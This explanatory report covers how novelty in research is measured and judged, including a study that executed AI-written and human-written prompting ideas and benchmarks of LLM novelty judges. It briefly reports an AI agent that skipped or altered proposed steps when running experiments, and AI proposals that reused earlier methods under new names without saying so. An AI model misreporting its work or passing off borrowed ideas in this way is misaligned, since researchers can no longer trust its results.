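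Authors add to this effect by choosing what to submit. Most surprising hypotheses in the example are false, and researchers may never submit papers about them, so journals mainly receive papers about the ones that worked. The studies also differ in who made the decision. Boudreau and colleagues found a penalty for novelty in reviewers' scores, whereas the preference for it at journals came mostly from editors, whose job includes finding papers that people will want to read.

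### Calculating novelty from references

Bibliometric measures usually define novelty as an unusual combination of existing ideas. They use the journals in a paper's reference list as a proxy for those ideas, on the theory that a paper citing both a surgery journal and a linguistics journal probably combines knowledge that researchers rarely bring together. Uzzi and colleagues introduced the most widely used version in 2013. They compared how often papers cite two journals together with how often they would if citations were shuffled at random, and expressed the difference in standard deviations.

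Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, describe a simpler variant, which starts by listing every pair of references that appear in the same paper in a given year:

commonness of journals A and B = (pairs with A and B × all pairs) / (pairs with A × pairs with B)

Suppose there are a million pairs, of which 10,000 include journal A, 2,000 include journal B and two include both. The commonness is 2 × 1,000,000 / (10,000 × 2,000) = 0.1. A paper's novelty score is the negative natural logarithm of the commonness at the 10th percentile of its pairs, so it reflects the most unusual part of the reference list. If the 10th-percentile commonness is 0.1, the score is about 2.3.

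Jian Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) proposed a stricter measure that counts only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Each new pair adds 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two journals' citation patterns, so linking distant fields counts for more than linking neighboring ones. However, a pair counts only if another paper reuses it within three years. This requirement builds a little success into the measure, and it means a funder couldn't calculate the score for a new proposal.

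Experts agree with these scores only loosely. Bornmann and colleagues used F1000Prime, a service in which biologists and doctors recommend papers and tag them with labels such as "new finding", "hypothesis" or "confirmation". A paper that scored one standard deviation higher on the commonness-based measure was expected to have only about 7.5% more "new finding" tags. The stricter measure matched the experts' tags in only some cases, and Bornmann and colleagues advise against relying on it. Their data cover only recommended papers, so the agreement might be better across all papers. The tags are also a crude test of novelty, because a paper can be tagged "new finding" just for presenting original data.

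A reference list may be a poor record of where an idea came from. Bornmann and colleagues cite interviews in which researchers who wrote landmark papers in their own field said their ideas came from practical problems and conversations with colleagues. These researchers used references mainly to put the idea in context. Zhao and Zhang conclude that peer review is still the only generally accepted way to assess novelty across disciplines.

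We therefore can't assume that findings about bibliometric novelty also apply to reviewers' novelty ratings. Suppose bibliometric novelty has a correlation of 0.3 with reviewers' ratings and 0.1 with later success. The correlation between the ratings and success could still be anywhere from −0.92 to 0.98. Values near either end are unlikely, but the other two correlations barely narrow the range.

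### Citations to novel papers

Novel papers can take a long time to attract citations. Using their own measure of novelty, Jian Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that moderately novel papers took at least nine years to become significantly more likely than others to be among the most cited, according to a summary on Social Science Space. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with impact factors (average citations per recent article) 18% lower than those of the journals that published comparable papers.

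Among the submissions that Teplitskiy and colleagues studied, by contrast, the most novel manuscripts had nearly 30% more citations after one year than the least novel. After five years the relationship was negative, but that result depended on which other factors the researchers adjusted for, and it came from far fewer papers, all from the two biology journals. In an earlier draft, *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (2021), Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues also reported that novelty was not strongly associated with either risk or reward in citations, contrary to the common view that novel papers have both more failures and more great successes. However, papers good enough to submit to *Cell* may vary less than research projects in general, because they exclude projects that failed outright.

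### More large successes and fewer successes

Average results can hide what makes novel work attractive. Suppose a funder supports 100 conventional projects and 100 novel ones, with these results:

| Result | Conventional projects | Novel projects |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 40 | 70 |
| Modest success | 58 | 25 |
| Major success | 2 | 5 |

A novel project is half as likely as a conventional one to succeed at all (30% against 60%) but two and a half times as likely to be a major success (5% against 2%). If a modest success counts as 1 and a major success as V, the average value is 0.58 + 0.02V for conventional projects and 0.25 + 0.05V for novel ones. Novel projects have the higher average value only if a major success is worth more than 11 modest ones.

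The right choice also depends on who is choosing. A student with time for one project would have a 60% chance of some success with a conventional idea and 30% with a novel one. A funder with money for 20 projects would have a 33% chance of at least one major success if all were conventional and 64% if all were novel.

A follow-up study of these projects could reach opposite conclusions about novelty depending on how it defined success. Novelty would have a correlation of −0.30 with having any success but 0.08 with having a major one. A researcher would need about 80 projects to have an 80% chance of detecting the negative correlation, and about 1,200 to have the same chance of detecting the positive one. Small studies are therefore much more likely to find that novel projects succeed less often than to find that they have major successes more often.

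Studies of published papers have the opposite problem. They exaggerate the payoff from novelty if novel projects fail more often and failures go unpublished. If the failures in the table, whose figures are invented, never reached a journal, major successes would make up 2 of 60 published conventional projects (3%) and 5 of 30 published novel ones (17%). Novel papers would be five times as likely as conventional ones to be major successes, although novel projects were only two and a half times as likely.

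### A separate score for innovation

*How should novelty be valued in science?* notes that NIH applications have an "Innovation" section where scientists must list what makes their research novel. For most research project grants, though, reviewers no longer score innovation separately from significance.

The old innovation score may have added little to predictions of ordinary success if it overlapped with the other scores as much as novelty ratings do elsewhere. Among Si and colleagues' reviewers, novelty and excitement ratings had a correlation of 0.72. If innovation and significance scores were as strongly correlated, and each had a correlation of 0.2 with results, the best combination of the two would have a correlation of only about 0.22 with results.

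An innovation score could still help identify projects with a small chance of major success, even though such projects would barely affect its correlation with average results. Reviewers now score innovation and significance together, so a proposal can earn a top score for importance without being novel. That may be fair to useful, familiar research, but a funder that wants a certain share of unconventional projects can no longer use the scores to identify them.

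### Golden tickets and runners-up

Some funders have changed their rules to give unusual proposals a better chance. One such rule, the golden ticket, lets a single reviewer guarantee funding for a proposal even if the rest of the panel would reject it. Haining Wang, who compared this rule with alternatives using rejected ICLR papers, reports that the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer in one of its programs a golden ticket since 2017, and that the US National Science Foundation proposed trials in its 2027 budget request. It seems fairly common for a rejected proposal to have a supporter on the panel. In Swiss data that Wang cites, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals (22%) had at least one reviewer whose vote was above the funding line.

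The argument for golden tickets is that novel proposals divide reviewers, so they lose out when scores are averaged. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) make a similar case against averaging in *Choose Your Moments*, writing that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. But Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers' scores were no more spread out for novel proposals than for others, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found no more disagreement about novel manuscripts. If novel work doesn't divide reviewers, a rule that favors proposals with a lone supporter won't select much of it.

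To test whether a lone supporter knows something the average score misses, Wang compared the runners-up (the rejected papers with the highest average scores) with papers whose best score was furthest above the second best, after adjusting for the average and the number of reviewers. With the size of each group set at 10% of the number of accepted papers, the runners-up ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). In a separate test, Wang matched papers with the same average score, year and number of reviewers. Across 698 pairs, papers with at least one score good enough for acceptance did no better than those without (a difference of 0.17 points, interval −2.60 to 2.76).

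These results are a good reason to doubt that one high score reveals hidden quality, but real golden tickets might work better. A reviewer with only one ticket has to decide which proposal most deserves it, and may know things that a score doesn't express. The adjustment for the average also removes papers that had one enthusiastic supporter and were fairly popular with everyone else, and a reviewer might use a ticket on just such a proposal. When Wang ranked papers by their highest score without this adjustment, they did almost as well as the runners-up (5.6 points better than a lottery, compared with 6.6).

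The choice of outcome measure also matters. Golden tickets are meant for finding rare, transformative work, whereas Wang compared average citation percentiles. A percentile can't go above 100, so a paper that founds a new field scores barely higher than one that makes the top 1%. In the earlier example, novel projects would have a worse average percentile because most fail, even if their few major successes made them the better investment.

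Evidence from real grants is limited but fairly encouraging for proposals that just miss the funding cutoff. Wang describes a study of the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, which used stimulus money to fund 165 projects that had missed the usual cutoff. These projects had no clear disadvantage in citations per dollar compared with 458 projects that had met it. This supports funding more proposals just below the cutoff, but it doesn't show that those proposals were more novel.

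Another option is to let program staff choose. At ARPA-E, a US agency for energy research, program directors tend to pick proposals that reviewers disagree about or describe as creative. Wang cites a study that found no significant drop in the projects' short-term performance. Funders can also hold a lottery among proposals that pass an initial review, as New Zealand's Health Research Council does in one scheme. Reviewers then can't penalize novelty by ranking the remaining proposals, but they can still screen out novel proposals in the initial review.

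Changing how funders treat failure may matter more than changing how they combine scores. Wang thinks the clearest evidence that any rule increases exceptional work comes from a program that tolerated failure over a long period. NIH panels, by contrast, appear to penalize grant renewal applicants who change direction. Scientists who expect this have a reason to avoid unusual projects, and better scoring can't help ideas that are never submitted.

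## The experiment that executed AI-written and human-written ideas

Two linked studies by Si, Yang and Hashimoto are the closest anyone has come to carrying out research proposals regardless of their ratings. In the first, researchers reviewed AI-written and human-written proposals without knowing which were which. In the second, other researchers carried out 43 of the proposals, and a mostly new panel reviewed the finished projects. Together, the studies compare AI and human ideas before and after execution, and provide a small test of whether a proposal's scores predict how the project will turn out.

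### Collecting the ideas

All the proposals were for research on prompting, which means improving an LLM's output by changing its instructions instead of retraining it. Si and colleagues chose prompting because prompting projects need little computing hardware and a few have been very influential. They set seven topics, including reducing social bias, improving code and getting models to judge their own uncertainty.

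The human proposals came from 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Each had ten days to write one proposal for $300, and the five with the best reviews earned another $1,000. The writers had published 12 papers on average and spent about five and a half hours on the task. Most (37 of 49) thought of their idea on the spot. On average, they ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The AI's ideas were therefore compared with fairly ordinary ideas from capable researchers.

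The AI proposals came from the research agent described earlier, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Removing near-duplicates left about 200 of its 4,000 short ideas on each topic. Si and colleagues took two sets of 49 AI proposals from this pool, matching the human proposals topic by topic. An LLM judge ranked the proposals for the first set. Chenglei Si, the first author, chose the second set by hand to see how good the AI's ideas could be with better selection. Seventeen proposals were in both sets.

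To keep writing style from revealing whether a proposal came from a person or an AI, all the proposals followed the same template, and an LLM edited them into one style. Si checked that the editing hadn't changed the content of the human proposals. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the edited AI and human proposals apart were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. However, the AI proposals were about 30% longer, which may have made them look more thorough.

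### The novelty result

Seventy-nine reviewers wrote 298 reviews, two to four for each proposal. Some had also written proposals, but nobody reviewed their own. The averages in the table weight each proposal equally.

| Score (1 to 10) | Human | AI, ranked by LLM | AI, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
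| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

Both sets of AI proposals scored significantly higher for novelty than the human ones. Si and colleagues tested this in three ways, treating each review, each proposal or each reviewer as one data point. The third test compares scores from the same reviewer, so a lenient reviewer can't create a difference. On average, reviewers gave the LLM-ranked AI proposals 0.94 points more for novelty than the human proposals they read.

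The other differences were smaller or less consistent. Reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel, but they did not rate the LLM-ranked proposals significantly better overall than the human ones in any of the three tests.

Reviewers agreed very little about individual proposals. Si and colleagues split each proposal's reviewers in half at random, used one half's scores to pick out the best and worst quarters of proposals, and checked whether the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same test on ICLR submissions about language models gave 71.9%. Si and colleagues suspect that proposals are harder to agree on because they have no results.

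The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the novelty scores' reliability. Averaging each proposal's reviews reduced the standard deviation of novelty scores from about 1.7 to 1.2, almost as much as it would have if reviewers had scored at random. This implies a reliability of roughly 0.12 for one reviewer and 0.23 for the average of the two or three who read each proposal. The estimate is imprecise, but well below the 0.34 implied by conference reviewers' preferences between papers. The difference between AI and human proposals can still be real, because errors in individual scores largely cancel out across 49 proposals. A funder choosing between two proposals wouldn't benefit from averaging over so many.

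Vagueness may have helped the AI proposals look new. Reviewers often complained that the AI proposals didn't explain how a step would work, and found the human proposals better grounded in existing research. In an extreme case from *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), a test with LLM judges, the system with the highest novelty score had the lowest quality score, because its ideas were too vague to match any specific earlier paper. Human reviewers could also mistake vagueness for novelty, but nobody has checked whether they did here.

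Some of the AI ideas also weren't new. Si and colleagues published four AI proposals from the first study as examples, and Gupta and Pruthi included them in their search for copying. The researchers behind the earlier papers confirmed that one proposal matched an existing method step by step and another borrowed heavily from earlier work. The first proposed a way to measure a language model's uncertainty, and used the term "resonance graph" for what the original paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix". The study's reviewers didn't notice the match and gave it an average overall score of 6. Four examples are too few to estimate how often this happened.

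### Carrying out 43 of the ideas

Si and colleagues first tried using an AI agent to carry out the ideas. Its code ran, but the agent often skipped or changed steps in the proposed method or the baselines, so the results could be misleading. They therefore hired people for the second study. The group has since built an automated system for carrying out ideas, described in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

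In the second study, Si and colleagues let researchers choose their preferred topics, then gave each researcher a random idea from one of those topics so that nobody could pick the most promising one. The researchers didn't know whether their idea came from a person or an AI. Each had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe the results in a four-page paper. They earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for finishing.

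Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished, 24 with AI ideas and 19 with human ones. Almost everyone who left did so for personal reasons. One project stopped because the idea was so vague that the researcher would have had to invent part of the method.

Participants could change the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They made an average of 3.1 changes to each AI idea and 2.9 to each human one, such as using a newer model or adding a stronger baseline. Some changes fixed mistakes. One AI proposal called for a dataset that doesn't exist, and another for two datasets that lacked the information the experiment needed.

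The new panel of 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project. They saw the paper and the code but not the source of the idea. After scoring the paper, they compared it with an outline of the original idea and rated how closely the project had followed it. These ratings averaged 6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas, and the code was equally good in both groups.

One finished project, based on a human idea, was designed to make a language model act as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge. One copy of the model classified each question as forbidden or ordinary, a second answered the ordinary questions, a third avoided answering the forbidden ones, and a fourth checked the answer before the user saw it. The system answered 26% of questions about weapons-relevant biology correctly, compared with 71% for the unmodified model. Its score on a general knowledge test fell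 only from 61% to 58%. Reviewers gave the project 5.3 overall, the highest score among eight randomly chosen examples in the paper but below the acceptance threshold of 6.

### How the scores changed

The table compares scores for the same 43 ideas before and after execution. The ideation-execution gap is the execution score minus the ideation score, so a negative gap means an idea scored lower after it was executed.

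| Score | AI before | AI after | AI gap | Human before | Human after | Human gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

Before execution, AI ideas scored significantly higher than human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards, they averaged lower than human ideas on all four. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more, even on novelty, where their drop was about one point larger.

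The AI ideas clearly lost their lead, but this study can't show that they ended up behind the human ideas. When Si and colleagues treated each review as a separate data point, the human projects scored significantly higher for excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality. But five reviews of one project are not independent evidence about human and AI ideas in general. When each project counts once, none of the differences is significant. For effectiveness, the human projects were ahead by 0.66 points, and the reported p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 1.7.

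Neither group did well. Both averages for effectiveness were below 5, the score for mixed results. An overall score of 4 means a paper is acceptable work but not good enough for a major conference.

### Whether early scores predicted later ones

The change in average scores doesn't show whether ratings can identify the better ideas within a group. If every AI idea had lost 1.05 points for novelty, the average would have fallen just as much, but the finished projects would have ranked in the same order as the proposals. The human ideas' average novelty score hardly changed, yet the highest-scoring proposals weren't generally the highest-scoring projects.

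Si and colleagues report the correlation between each score before execution and the same score after it. The 95% intervals in the table use the small-sample formula given earlier. The last column combines the two groups' correlations, giving more weight to the larger group.

| Score, before and after | AI ideas (24) | Human ideas (19) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 (−0.42 to 0.39) | −0.08 (−0.52 to 0.38) | −0.05 (−0.35 to 0.27) |
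| Excitement | −0.32 (−0.64 to 0.09) | 0.21 (−0.27 to 0.60) | −0.10 (−0.40 to 0.22) |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 (−0.25 to 0.54) | 0.02 (−0.44 to 0.47) | 0.11 (−0.21 to 0.41) |
| Overall | −0.09 (−0.48 to 0.32) | 0.16 (−0.32 to 0.57) | 0.02 (−0.30 to 0.33) |

A single correlation across all 43 projects would be misleading. AI ideas scored higher than human ideas before execution and lower afterwards, and this reversal would push the correlation down even if early scores predicted later ones well within each group.

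The correlations for novelty are close to zero, but the intervals are wide. Within either group, the true correlation could be nearly 0.4, which would make novelty scores a useful guide, or so negative that a funder would do better to pick the ideas rated least novel. The combined estimate makes a correlation of 0.4 unlikely but is compatible with one of 0.2. At 0.2, the top-rated of 100 ideas would beat the average idea by half a standard deviation.

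Chance could reasonably explain the negative correlation for excitement among AI ideas, which Si and colleagues describe as moderate. Its interval includes zero, and it is the most extreme of eight correlations.

Such unreliable scores would also be expected to produce low correlations. The novelty scores of finished projects seem to have a reliability of about 0.5, by the same kind of estimate as before. If both panels had judged the same quality with only random error, the expected correlation would be √(0.23 × 0.5), or about 0.34. Even the combined data would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a correlation that size. The result is therefore poor evidence that novelty can't be judged in advance, though it is better evidence that two or three reviewers' scores aren't enough to judge it.

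Reviewers appear to have agreed much more about effectiveness once they could see the results. The estimated reliability of the average score is about 0.1 for a proposal's expected effectiveness and about 0.8 for a finished project's effectiveness. Part of the increase comes from having more reviewers, but most comes from reviewers agreeing more.

The table also can't show whether novelty ratings predict success, because it compares each score only with the same score after execution. Testing that would require comparing proposals' novelty scores with the finished projects' effectiveness or overall scores. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, although Si and colleagues have released their data. Even if someone did, there are so few projects that the interval would extend about 0.3 on either side of the estimate.

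Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) seem to have published the only reuse of these projects, in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They used 35 of the ideas to test whether a language model could forecast which would beat their baselines, but didn't check whether the early novelty scores were related to the results.

### Why the AI ideas lost more

Si and colleagues attribute much of the gap to reviewers' assumption that a proposed method would work. One reviewer called an AI idea exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Another wrote that success was "pretty hard to predict" and scored the idea as if the experiments had gone well. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the experimental results.

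This explains why a proposal that fails should lose points, but not why AI ideas lost so many more than human ones. Reviewers of human proposals had no results either, yet their average forecast of effectiveness was almost exactly right. Si and colleagues support their explanation with reviewer comments, but the ones they quote are all about AI ideas. They also counted what reviewers discussed in proposals and in finished projects, but didn't separate AI from human ideas. Perhaps reviewers gave AI proposals more benefit of the doubt because the methods sounded more impressive, but the study doesn't test that.

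Reviewers also paid little attention to experiment design when they read proposals. In the finished papers, they noticed missing baselines, unusual metrics and methods that cost too much to run. AI plans may have had more of these problems. Participants made 13 changes to metrics across the 24 AI ideas but only five across the 19 human ideas, and the AI projects scored lower for soundness (4.73 compared with 5.38). However, the total number of changes per idea was almost the same for both groups, so the AI plans weren't obviously worse in every respect.

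Researchers dropped a proposed human evaluation when executing six of the AI ideas, but none of the human ones. One of the six proposals called for native speakers of several languages to judge a model's answers, which a reviewer of the proposal said could be a major contribution. The researcher used an LLM judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticized the lack of human judgment. These cases don't explain the average gap, because excluding all six ideas slightly increases the AI group's drop on every measure, to 1.11 points for novelty and 1.92 for effectiveness.

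A stricter second panel isn't a good explanation either, because it should have lowered all the scores of human ideas too, and only their overall score fell noticeably, by 0.63 points. If that drop reflects a general change in standards, it accounts for about a third of the AI ideas' drop in overall score and none of their drop on the other measures. At least 18 of the second panel's 58 reviewers had also reviewed proposals in the first study. The second panel could still have been stricter about weaknesses more common in AI ideas.

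Regression to the mean is a more serious possibility. When a group scores unusually high partly by luck, its next scores tend to be closer to normal. The executed AI ideas had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with 5.48 for all 49 LLM-ranked proposals and 5.57 for the ones Si chose, so they were better than usual or lucky. The executed human ideas were slightly below their group's average, at 4.83 compared with 5.10.

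These figures give a rough upper limit on how much luck could explain. If the executed ideas' scores differed from the LLM-ranked and human averages only by luck, the AI ideas' effectiveness scores should have fallen by about 0.5 points and the human ideas' scores should have risen by about 0.3, even if reviewers learned nothing from the execution. Luck would then account for 0.8 of the 1.83-point difference between the two gaps. For overall scores, it could explain up to 0.65 of the 1.35 points, or nearly half. For novelty, it could explain only about 0.1 of the 1.04 points, because the executed ideas had close to average novelty scores for their groups. The larger drop for AI ideas is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain for every measure except novelty.

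Selection may have affected the AI ideas in another way. Each had ranked above many other proposals on the same topic based only on its text, and such a ranking can favor ideas with hidden flaws as well as good ideas. The human ideas went through no such ranking after submission. Measuring this effect would require executing a random sample of the AI's proposals as well as the top-ranked ones.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, provide a small example of text being a poor guide to whether an idea will work. They took 26 pairs of ideas, each with a version that researchers had carried out and a rewrite that nobody had tested. A judge who saw only the text rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs. Those ten rewrites might have worked at least as well if tested, but the judge had no evidence that they would work at all.

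The people who carried out the ideas may also have contributed to the gap. They spent an average of 94 hours on AI ideas and 113 on human ones, though Si and colleagues consider this difference unsurprising in such a small sample. More work might have produced better papers, or people might have stopped sooner because the AI methods clearly weren't working. But those with AI ideas were somewhat more familiar with their topics, which should have helped. The lower hours also suggest that the AI ideas weren't especially hard to carry out, at least once participants had dropped the expensive human evaluations.

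The fall in novelty scores is the hardest part to explain, because the rules didn't allow changes to the method. Reviewers may have recognized something familiar once code showed what each step of a vaguely described idea did. Disappointing results may also have made the whole project seem less original. Ideas that lost more points overall tended to lose more for novelty (correlation 0.81), but the link with lost points for effectiveness was weaker (0.43). Both explanations fit these figures. Asking new reviewers to score the novelty of the finished methods with the results removed would help to separate them.

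### How far the results apply

The studies cover only prompting research, where one person can test an idea in about a hundred hours. Reviewers might be better or worse at judging ideas that require new data, a large training run or a laboratory. Si and colleagues make no claim about other fields.

Each result also depended on the skill of the one researcher who executed the idea, a drawback of execution that *IdeaScientist* (2026) notes. Random assignment keeps differences in skill from consistently favoring AI-written or human-written ideas, but the 23 people who didn't finish could have biased the comparison if those with weak ideas from one group were more likely to drop out.

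The ban on changing the method made the comparison fairer but less like ordinary research. Li and Chen point out that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project started with, because researchers revise it as results come in. A proposal with a fixable flaw would do badly under the study's rules but might do well in a normal laboratory. The study therefore tests how good the ideas were as written, and it can't show whether AI or human ideas would benefit more from revision.

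Comparing individual ideas also reveals little about the range of ideas an AI can produce, because an AI could match people on average scores while repeatedly suggesting the same few kinds of project. Gupta and Pruthi found that the titles of proposals from the same agent were about three-quarters as varied as those of human papers on the same topics. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the whole distribution of AI ideas with the ideas in published papers.

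All the AI ideas came from a simple agent built around the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap could be smaller for later models if they write more precise proposals or anticipate more of the problems that came up during execution. It could also be larger if they are better at making proposals sound convincing. Repeating the experiment at the same size with a newer model would take about 4,400 hours of skilled work, not counting the time to review the results.

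## Language models as judges of novelty

Research agents can write far more ideas than a panel could read, so they often use an LLM judge to decide which ones to keep. Some judges rely only on what the model learned in training. Others check novelty in four steps, each of which can go wrong: they extract the idea from a document, retrieve earlier papers, compare the idea with them, and return a score or verdict.

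### Where a novelty check fails

Liu and Zhai tested ten automated systems by changing which earlier papers they could use for comparison. They took 100 papers on each of ten AI research topics, collected earlier work on the same topic, and had the systems score each paper's novelty. They then altered the collection and ran the systems again. Adding a copy of the paper to the collection should lower its novelty score. In a harder test, they reworded some of the paper's claims and put each one into a different earlier paper. Replacing the whole collection with papers from an unrelated field should raise the score.

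The table shows how often six of the systems moved in the right direction. The first two use embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers so that software can measure how far apart two texts are.

| System and method | Copy added | Paraphrase added | Quarter of claims scattered | Unrelated field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest paper | 100% | 99% | 66% | 100% |
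| Density of nearby papers | 99% | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| AutoResearchClaw, word overlap | 100% | 60% | 2% | 3% |
| NovaScore, claim by claim | 73% | 49% | 43% | 46% |
| AI Scientist judge, LLM with literature search | 70% | 73% | 50% | 89% |
| RAG-Novelty, LLM with summary of related work | 28% | 26% | 24% | 29% |

A score that changed at random would be right half the time, but some systems are far below 50% because unchanged scores count as failures. The embedding systems caught almost every copy and paraphrase, but none of the six systems reliably detected old claims scattered across several papers.

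The extraction step explains part of this pattern. An embedding turns a whole document into a single point, so a duplicate is easy to find, but an idea whose parts come from four different papers may not be close to any of them. NovaScore splits a document into claims and searches for each one separately. Its score changed by about the same amount whether Liu and Zhai put all the claims into one paper or spread them across several. Checking claims separately helps detect scattered overlap, but it does not account for ideas that are new because of how they combine known parts.

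Retrieval is harder with real predecessors than with planted copies. The Idea Novelty Checker built by Shahid and colleagues gathers a broad set of papers by searching for keywords and text snippets, then narrows and re-ranks the set. Narrowing too far can discard the relevant predecessor. Liu and Zhai tested three systems on the 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer had named an earlier paper to dispute a submission's novelty. Adding the named paper lowered the nearest-paper score in only 25% of cases, because that score changes only if the added paper is the closest. Comparing against about 20 neighbors instead would include the named paper more than half the time.

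A more careful comparison step can detect overlap with earlier work. OpenNovelty, another of the ten systems, writes an assessment that cites specific earlier papers. In a smaller test on two topics, it identified every exact copy, at least 96% of paraphrases and about 77% of scattered claims, with no false alarms on 99 unaltered cases. However, the collections contained only one or two thousand papers, and the planted claims were rewordings of the paper's own, so real overlap would be harder to find.

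The final score can also fail to reflect what the earlier steps found. RAG-Novelty returns a whole number from 1 to 10, which usually stayed the same even when an exact copy was available. In *Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models for Novelty Assessment in Scholarly Publications*, Lin, Peng and Fang had tested it on 15,000 pairs of papers published two to ten years apart, assuming that the later paper was always more novel. A system could do well on that test just by recognizing recent terminology.

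Other systems combine several scores. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated ideas, uses

final novelty = 0.7 × score from text similarity + 0.3 × LLM's estimate

Suppose an LLM recognizes an old idea in new words and rates its novelty 0.2 out of 1, but the unusual wording results in a similarity-based score of 0.9. The final score is 0.69, so the idea looks fairly novel even though the LLM rated it correctly.

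Liu and Zhai also tested the tournament that Si and colleagues used to rank AI-written proposals. Adding a copy of a paper to the tournament lowered the paper's rank about as much as adding an unrelated paper did. The tournament compares papers on which is more likely to be accepted, a criterion that doesn't specifically penalize copying. It therefore offered little protection against the borrowed proposals that Gupta and Pruthi later found.

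A paper should look less novel when compared with later work, which often absorbs its contribution, but no system reliably gave it a lower score. Embeddings may reflect the vocabulary of a period more than the ideas. A repeated novelty check could therefore miss that another group published an idea while it was being executed.

### Agreement with human labels

Schopf and Färber built RINoBench, a set of 1,381 ideas that an LLM extracted from ICLR 2022 and 2023 submissions. They kept submissions whose reviewers closely agreed, averaged the novelty scores and converted them to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Seven models then scored 277 of the ideas on the same scale, given the titles and abstracts of related papers.

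The main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of ideas given a score that deserved it) with recall (the share of ideas deserving a score that received it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 for each of the five scores, so the 15 ideas labeled 1 count as much as the 87 labeled 3. GPT-5 did best, with a macro-F1 of 17.2 out of 100, but guessing at random in proportion to how common each score was would get about 20. None of the seven models correctly identified any of the ideas that were not novel.

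The models mostly gave 3s and 4s. Their scores were off by at least 0.93 points on average, whereas a 3 for every idea would have been off by only 0.86. Yet their written explanations used many of the same arguments as the reviewers'. *Beyond “Not Novel Enough”* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2026) also reports close agreement between LLMs' and human reviewers' reasoning about novelty. A convincing explanation is therefore little reason to trust a model's score.

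Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Think-Probe-Respond* and found no improvement. The best of six, Claude Opus 4.5, had a macro-F1 of 17.1. They argue that a model's internal activity reflects an idea's novelty, but its answer defaults to a middle score. To get around this, they trained a simple classifier to predict the reviewers' score from that activity at the end of the model's reasoning, and inserted the prediction into the model's answer. This raised the average macro-F1 across nine open models to 22.3, only slightly above proportional guessing.

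The classifier's success is weak evidence that the models contain more information about novelty than their scores reflect. It averaged 20.0 using activity from the start of the reasoning, so the reasoning added only about two points. Macro-F1 is also a strict measure for a judge that only needs to rank ideas, since a model that never gives a 1 or a 5 could still be useful if it tended to give its 4s to the more novel ideas. The labels are ICLR's novelty scores, which partly reflect general quality.

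*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) avoided those scores by using the text of ICLR 2026 reviews. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the paper was accepted with ratings in the top tenth of its area. Papers in the low-novelty group met the opposite conditions. For a second comparison, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ideas in one attempt without literature, and assumed these were less novel than the top papers. A computer science professor who didn't know the sources checked 30 pairs, most of which the best judge had got wrong, and picked the human idea every time.

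Six language-model judges assessed whether individual human-written ideas were novel. Their macro-F1 scores ranged from 60.7 to 80.5, where guessing would get about 50. These scores may overstate how well the judges assess novelty. The novel and non-novel ideas also differed greatly in overall ratings, so a judge could do well just by recognizing good papers. Ordinary ideas are also harder to tell apart than the ones in this test.

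Small changes to the instructions had large effects. One prompt included a sentence saying that conference reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and the model had to identify the novel one. Removing that sentence lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs with an AI-written idea by 52.6 percentage points and changed its verdict on 55.8% of them. Ties count as errors in the accuracy figure, but the changed verdicts are a problem even if the labels are wrong, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

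No prompt helped every judge in every test. When judges assessed human-written ideas one at a time, removing a warning against trivial contributions raised GPT-5.4's macro-F1 by 10.0 points but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7. A developer who switched models would have to validate the prompt again.

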